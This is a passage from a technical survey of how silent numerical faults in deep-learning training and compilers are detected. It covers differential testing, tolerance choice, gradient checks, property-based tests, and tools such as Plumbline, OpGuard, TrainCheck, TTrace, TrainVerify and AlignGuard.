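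| A native crash occurs in a few runs | Easy | Hard, because it may leave no useful log and disappear under a debugger |
| One of 1,000 GPUs makes a job hang | Easy once the time limit expires | Often slow, because every rank may be waiting |
| A compiler fault occasionally drops the best next word | Hard | Hard |

Faults are harder to track down when they are harder to reproduce. If a crash occurs in 2% of runs, a developer needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). At six hours per run, those runs take about 37 days on one machine. A wrong number that appears every time takes seconds to reproduce, and the developer can follow the calculation until it first goes wrong.

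The worst cases are both silent and intermittent. When Claude's answers got worse in 2025, users complained, but their reports didn't lead Anthropic straight to the cause. The company said that three faults had produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause (quoted in InfoQ, 2025).

Surveys rarely distinguish between noticing, diagnosing and repairing a fault. Most respondents to Tambon and colleagues' survey called silent bugs more problematic than other bugs, but the question didn't specify which of these was harder. The respondents did rate diagnosis and repair separately for each kind of silent bug. For wrong parameter settings, 56% considered diagnosis hard and 42% considered repair hard. For slowdowns, 55% considered diagnosis hard and 64% considered repair hard. This difference seems plausible, since correcting an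 ignored setting may take one line, while making slow code faster may require a new design.

Silent faults can also be complicated to fix. Among the Keras bugs whose exact fix Tambon and colleagues could identify, about half needed several different kinds of change. They warn that this may be partly because they collected the bugs from users' reports, and one report can lead to several fixes.

Developers also have to confirm that a repair worked. If a program used to crash every time, they can rerun it and see whether it finishes, although finishing doesn't prove that the output is right. For a silent fault, they need the reference answer they lacked when the fault went unnoticed.

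## Checks that expose silent faults

Developers who don't know the right answer can compare two calculations that should agree, or check a result against a rule that every correct result satisfies. Both methods are partial oracles, meaning they detect only some faults. The comparison misses a fault that changes both results equally, and the rule misses a fault if the wrong result still satisfies it.

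### Differential testing and tolerance

Differential testing runs the same computation on the same input in two ways and compares the outputs. The faults it can reveal depend on how the two runs differ.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| CPU against GPU | A fault in one device's kernel | A fault in code or a formula that both devices use |
| Eager against compiled | A fault in the compiler | A fault in an operator that both modes run |
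| Old version against new | A fault that arrived between the two versions | A fault that is in both |
| One library against another | A fault in one library's code | A fault that both libraries copied from the same source |

A comparison of versions also reports intended changes, such as PyTorch's decision to turn TF32 off by default.

Correct programs can round differently, so testers usually accept small differences. The `allclose` functions in NumPy and PyTorch accept a result a, compared with a reference b, if

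|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

By default, the absolute tolerance atol is 10⁻⁸ and the relative tolerance rtol is 10⁻⁵. If b is 1,000,000, the rule accepts an error of up to about 10. If b is tiny, atol matters more. When the correct result is 10⁻⁹ and the library returns 0, the difference is below 10⁻⁸, so the result passes despite a relative error of 100%.

Such an error can have a large effect in the Adam optimizer, which divides by √v + 10⁻⁸, where v is a running average of the squared gradient. If a weight's gradient stays at 10⁻⁵, v should be 10⁻¹⁰, and with a learning rate of 0.001 the weight changes by about 0.001 per step. If a fault sets v to 0, the comparison still passes, but the weight changes by 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁸ = 1 per step, about 1,000 times too much.

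Setting atol to zero would catch this error but also reject harmless rounding. When the reference is 0, the rule would then allow no error, so it would reject the result of 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3, which is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ in 64-bit arithmetic.

In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that no single tolerance works for every tensor. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw output scores but point to a serious bug in a loss. A looser tolerance causes fewer false alarms but can hide a gradient that has lost a few rows.

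### Setting the tolerance from measured noise

A tester can instead measure how much correct runs differ and set the tolerance above that. Plumbline, the system that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, does this when it compares a training framework's gradients with those of the model's official code. For each group of layers it calculates the relative error

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient and ‖·‖ is the norm. It then measures how much two runs of the standard setup differ, and how much the reference changes when it runs in 16 bits instead of 32. A group fails if s is more than four times the larger of these two noise levels. If they are 0.5% and 1%, for example, the limit is 4%.

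The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in steps without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in steps that had a known defect and failed the check. The limit of 4 therefore has only a small margin on either side. The 4.35 figure excludes any defect too small to make a step fail the check.

Plumbline has other checks that need no tolerance. Before loading a saved model, it fills every weight with NaN, so any weight the loading code skips is easy to find. To test exporting, it trains for one step with a learning rate of 0, after which the exported weights should exactly equal the originals. When a check must allow for rounding that could hide a fault, Plumbline also plants a fault in a copy of the data and confirms that the check catches it.

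Comparisons with a reference were the first checks to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems in Wen and colleagues' study. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that had passed separate checks for stable training. In one case, the loading code transposed some weight matrices in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The matrices were square, so transposing them didn't change their shapes. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then fell, and the run passed the stability checks. A coding agent noticed the mistake while reading the code, and a gradient comparison confirmed it.

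### Comparing every bit

Developers can avoid choosing a tolerance if they make two runs bit-for-bit identical. OpGuard, which Zhou and colleagues built for training at ByteDance, records a short fingerprint of the tensors at points such as linear layers and attention blocks. It lines up the fingerprints from two runs and reports the first pair that differs.

In one ByteDance job on about 1,000 GPUs, the gradient norm triggered an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days switching options and kernels without finding the cause. The cause was a race condition, an error that depends on timing, in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table. The kernel occasionally corrupted a few rows.

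The loss first differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. Because the loss was above 4, the default `allclose` tolerance would have been more than 0.00004, so that check would have missed the difference. An exact comparison detects it immediately.

Like ByteDance's replays for finding defective GPUs, this works only if correct runs give identical results. Zhou and colleagues found that identical results were possible more often than they had expected, even between some different training frameworks. OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 production bugs, 11 of which had gone unsolved for a long time. But developers normally start such a diagnosis because something already looks wrong, so we can learn little from these cases about faults that nobody suspects.

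### Faults on both sides

No tolerance, however strict, can reveal a fault that both sides share. Suppose the correct value is t and the two results are t + e₁ and t + e₂. The comparison measures

(t + e₁) − (t + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

If both results have an error of 5, the difference between them is 0. In the same way, SciPy and PyTorch could agree while both wrongly returned infinity for the same Bessel function.

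The tester can reduce this risk by choosing a reference that shares as little code as possible with the program under test. For example, Plumbline recalculates the optimizer's update from its definition in 64-bit arithmetic, but it relies on the official code for the model's layers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't reveal a bug in that code if a framework also runs it.

### Gradient checks

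A gradient check compares the gradient that the library calculates with an estimate from the function's own values. Take f(x) = x³ at x = 2, where the exact gradient is 3x² = 12. The tester moves x by a small step h = 0.001 in each direction and calculates the central difference:

(f(2.001) − f(1.999)) / 0.002 = (8.012006001 − 7.988005999) / 0.002 = 12.000001.

For this function, the estimate is 3x² + h², so the error is h², or 0.000001. Moving x in only one direction would give 12.006001, which is much less accurate. If the library returned 8 because it used the wrong formula, the check would fail.

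Rounding limits how small the step can be. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change the estimate above by about 0.001, which is 1,000 times the formula's own error. Testers therefore usually do the calculation in 64 bits. The optional gradient check in *torchtest2* first makes a 64-bit copy of the model.

But a 64-bit check can miss a fault that appears only at lower precision. PyTorch's 3-norm returned a NaN gradient for the 16-bit number 0.0001, probably because the number's square rounded to zero. In 64 bits, the square doesn't round to zero, so the check would pass. The check also doesn't test what the optimizer does with a correct gradient.

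Gradient checks can give false alarms where a function has a corner. The activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. At zero, PyTorch returns a gradient of 0, while the central difference gives 0.5. Neither value is a mistake, so testers avoid such inputs.

Checking every input separately takes two function evaluations per input, or two million for a tensor with a million entries. A faster test moves all the inputs at once in a random direction and needs only two evaluations. It can miss an error that hardly affects the slope in that direction, but repeating it with new directions makes this less likely.

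### Property-based tests

A property-based test takes a rule, such as "a variance is never negative", and generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. The variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. Suppose a library calculates it with a common shortcut, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, in 32-bit arithmetic. For 10,002 and 10,003, the correct variance is 0.25, but rounding gives:

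1. The squares are 100,040,004 and 100,060,009, which round to 100,040,000 and 100,060,008.
2. Their sum rounds to 200,100,000, so their mean is 100,050,000.
3. The mean of the two numbers is 10,002.5, and its square rounds to 100,050,008.
4. The variance is 100,050,000 − 100,050,008 = −8.

This result breaks the rule and exposes the fault without anyone needing to know the correct variance. But the neighbouring input, 10,001 and 10,002, gives exactly 0, which passes the test even though the correct answer is again 0.25.

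A stronger rule would catch both cases. Adding the same constant to every number shouldn't change the variance, so 10,001 and 10,002 should give the same result as 1 and 2. The shortcut gives 0.25 for the smaller pair and 0 for the larger one. The rule needs a tolerance because even a good algorithm loses some precision when the constant is very large.

The results therefore depend on how good the rule and the generated inputs are. If the test used only numbers between −10 and 10, the shortcut would probably never give a clearly negative variance.

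### Testing a model on one batch

Some rules apply to almost every neural network, so a tool can test them without knowing what the network is for. *torchtest2* runs 18 checks on a model with a single batch of data. These are three of them:

- *Batch independence.* The tool replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for the other examples stay the same.
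- *Initial loss.* An untrained classifier with C classes should have a cross-entropy loss near ln C, which is about 2.30 for ten classes.
- *Parameter changes.* One optimizer step should change every weight that the user wants to train.

The last check should expose faults like the one on Apple GPUs that stopped Adam from updating an encoder. The tool treats a weight that stays the same despite a nonzero gradient as a likely optimizer failure. If the gradient is exactly zero, it gives only a warning, because some correct models start with zero gradients.

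The tool's developer, Gwardys, planted silent bugs in 191 models from families not used in its design. The tool detected 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training and 40% for the checks in an older version. It raised no alarms for changes that had no effect on the model. On real models, it found that predictions from GCViT, an image classifier in the timm library, depended on the other images in the batch.

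The 78% applies only to the kinds of bugs the tool can detect. Those kinds included only 3 of 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow and 3 of the 18 silent training errors that TrainCheck's developers had published. Most of the others were outside the model or appeared only during a full training run.

### Learning rules from good runs

TrainCheck learns its rules, called training invariants, from programs that work. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues designed it to do this in four steps:

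1. It runs a good program and records the calls to library functions, the changes to the model and optimizer, and details such as the training step and rank. It stores a short hash of each tensor instead of the full values.
2. It generates possible rules from five templates. For example, two values should stay equal, or a call to one function should always lead to a certain change.
3. It goes through the records and notes where each rule holds and where it fails.
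4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If it can't find one, it discards the rule.

The fourth step matters for faults like the one in the BLOOM training run, where copies of the layer norms drifted apart. The rule "this weight is the same on every rank" is true for the layer norms but false for the layers that the software splits among ranks. In the records, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held, so a tool that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck needed a run on only two GPUs to find that the rule held for weights that the library had marked as not split.

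When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM fault, gradient clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the problem in the third. The BLOOM team had taken about 10 days to notice the drift. TrainCheck's rule requires exact equality, so even a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one value triggers a report.

The researchers reproduced 20 silent training errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one iteration of the fault taking effect. Tools that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two. Fourteen of the 20 errors came from outside the researchers' earlier collection of 88, which had guided TrainCheck's design, so the result doesn't depend only on those cases.

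TrainCheck missed an error that made training stop too early, because it didn't track the ordinary Python number that held the total step count. It also missed an error that damaged a model only while the model was being saved.

TrainCheck also helped to diagnose six new faults. Users had reported the symptoms, but nobody knew the causes, so these cases are better evidence that it can diagnose faults than that it can find unnoticed ones. In one case, a user had created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs. The preparation replaced the model's weights, but the optimizer still referred to the old ones, so the model learned nothing.

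Checking 100 rules slowed most programs by less than 2%, although a very small model took 1.6 times as long per step. Six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules, too many to check during training, so developers have to choose among them. Learning the rules took up to 38 hours, but this happens before training starts.

On 63 programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false-positive rate was below 2% when it learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with only two or three. If these rates are per rule, checking 100 rules at the 2% rate would give up to two false alarms on a typical healthy program.

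Taking the rules from a different kind of program usually left the rate about the same or lower. The rate rose for only one of the four kinds tested, from 0.65% to 2.62%. Even so, irrelevant alarms can make up a large share of the violations a developer has to read. For the optimizer with the old weights, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were irrelevant. Many of these came from rules that required a language model to call ReLU because the example program had done so. The researchers say such alarms were easy to dismiss, but they already knew the program had a problem.

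TrainCheck can also miss faults in features that the examples don't use. One of the 20 errors involved a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its layers. Only one of 15 DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model. If an example program already contains a fault, TrainCheck may fail to infer the rule that would expose it. TrainCheck also interferes with `torch.compile` and can't monitor what happens inside compiled kernels, and the hashes it uses don't show whether a number is slightly or completely wrong.

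### Checking a distributed program against a single-device one

A single-GPU program is usually simpler than a distributed version of the same model, so it can serve as a reference. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs both versions for one training step, using a model small enough to fit on one GPU. The tool gives both versions the same weights and data, reassembles each distributed tensor, and compares the tensors layer by layer.

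To set the tolerance, the tool runs the single-GPU program a second time with random changes to the input about as large as a rounding error. If these changes alter a layer's output by 1%, a difference of that size between the two versions is no reason to suspect a fault. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected rounding error in a network's output grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. In their experiments, faults caused errors around 100 times the precision of the 16-bit format, far above the rounding error.

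When one layer's output differs between the two versions, later layers may differ too because they receive its wrong output. The tool can therefore replace each layer's input with the same numbers in both versions. Correct layers then give matching outputs, and only the faulty one still differs.

TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the researchers had reproduced in the Megatron-LM framework and a related library, and found three new ones. For one known bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from the correct run's. TTrace detected that bug in 54 seconds.

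One step on a small model can't reveal a fault that appears only later or at full scale. The tool also summarises the error in each tensor as a single number, which may hide a fault confined to a few entries. If one entry in a tensor of a million equal entries becomes 0, the relative error is √(1/1,000,000), or 0.1%. That is less than the 0.8% gap between neighbouring numbers near 1 in the 16-bit format bf16.

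TTrace tests one set of inputs, so it gives empirical evidence that two programs agree. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) contrasts such tests with formal verification, which proves agreement for every input. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) use formal verification in *TrainVerify*. Their tool represents the model and its distributed version as algebraic formulas and uses a solver to prove that they are equal.

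Suppose one entry of a matrix product is c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and two ranks calculate one term each. If the ranks add their results, both hold the correct formula. If the library skips the addition, rank 0 holds only a₁b₁. The solver can give a counterexample, such as setting all four numbers to 1, which gives 1 on rank 0 instead of 2. The formulas use exact real numbers, so the tool needs no tolerance for rounding error.

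A large model would produce far too many formulas, but most of them repeat the same calculation on different numbers. The researchers prove that, for the usual operators, checking much smaller tensors with the same structure is enough. They also divide the model into stages. If each stage agrees with its distributed version for every input, the whole model does too.

The tool detected all 14 distributed-training bugs that the researchers reproduced, each within a minute. Checking a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs took eight hours, which is short compared with weeks of training, and the check doesn't need a large GPU cluster.

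The proof covers the plan for dividing the work, but not the kernels, the communication library or rounding. It also treats the single-device model as correct, so if that model contains a mistake, a successful proof shows only that the distributed version contains it too. The tool's current version reduces the optimizer to a simple update on each device, so it might miss a fault in the optimizer's code, such as the one that affected BLOOM.

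Lu and colleagues built the tool for nnScaler, a framework that already represents its plans as graphs. Megatron-LM doesn't, so its users would need extra software to extract a graph.

| Tool | What it needs | What it checks | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | A model and one batch | Built-in rules about outputs, gradients and updates | Faults in data loading, long runs or communication between GPUs |
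| TrainCheck | Good example runs | Learned rules, at every training step | Faults in compiled code or in features that the examples don't use |
| TTrace | A working single-GPU version | Tensors from one training step | Faults in both versions, or ones that need many steps |
| TrainVerify | Graphs of the original and distributed computation | Formulas, for all inputs | Faults in kernels, rounding or the original model |

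### How many compiler faults fuzzers find

Fuzzers can run differential tests on thousands of generated programs. Li and colleagues measured how well this works for PyTorch's compiler. From the 116 wrong-output bugs they had collected in `torch.compile`, they selected 77 that had a known developer fix and that they could reproduce on a released version with an ordinary CPU or GPU. They ran five fuzzers on PyTorch versions 2.0 to 2.7 and counted a bug as found if one of a fuzzer's tests failed on the code just before the fix and passed on the code just after it.

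| Fuzzer | How it creates tests | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRI | Learns which arguments are valid and builds models from them | 12 |
| WhiteFox | Uses an LLM to read the compiler's optimisation code | 12 |
| DeepConstr | Uses an LLM to work out which arguments are valid | 6 |
| Opera | Reuses tests from deep-learning libraries | 4 |
| NNSmith | Builds valid models from predefined rules | 4 |
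| All five together | | 26 of 77 (34%) |

The fuzzers found none of the 15 bugs in capturing or caching the program's graph. Eleven involved features that the generated programs rarely included, such as instructions that affect the program but aren't tensor operations. Finding the other four required a different oracle, because the fuzzers ran each compiled program only once and compared its output with eager mode. A fault in reusing an old graph may appear only on a later call with different inputs.

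The fuzzers also found only 6 of the 22 memory bugs. Their programs already included nearly all the operators that could trigger the missed bugs, but not in the right combinations. A test might include both `abs_`, which changes a tensor in place, and `unfold`, which creates a view, without ever applying one to the result of the other. Most of the missed operator bugs needed particular settings or extreme values. The number of operators a fuzzer covers can therefore be a misleading measure of how thoroughly it tests them.

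The 34% measures only part of what these fuzzers can do, because Li and colleagues didn't count crashes, or wrong outputs outside the benchmark. The benchmark also contains only bugs that someone had already noticed and developers had fixed.

The researchers used what they had learned to build AlignGuard. An LLM reads an old bug report and its fix, works out what triggered the bug, and writes rules for changing other tests. Each rule has a condition and an action. For example, if a program contains a view of a tensor, the action may be to change that view in place. A second, cheaper LLM applies the rules to 341 of PyTorch's own tests, and the tool compares the eager and compiled results.

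AlignGuard found 23 new wrong-output bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, labelled 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time the paper appeared. Twelve of the 23 were memory bugs, most of which involved changing a tensor in place through a view. Because nobody had reported these 23 bugs before, they are stronger evidence than the benchmark that such faults remain in current software. They don't show how AlignGuard would compare with the five fuzzers on the 77 known bugs, because AlignGuard had learned from the same collection.

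Three of the new bugs were graph-related, the kind that all five fuzzers had missed. In each, compiled code and eager code drew different random numbers. One example appeared only if the input had more than 16 elements and an unusual memory layout, so a test with a smaller input would have passed.

AlignGuard still relies on the usual comparison with a tolerance. It uses PyTorch's `assert_close` function, which by default accepts an absolute error of 10⁻⁵ for 32-bit numbers. It would therefore miss a compiler fault that turned 0.000001 into 0, however many programs it generated.
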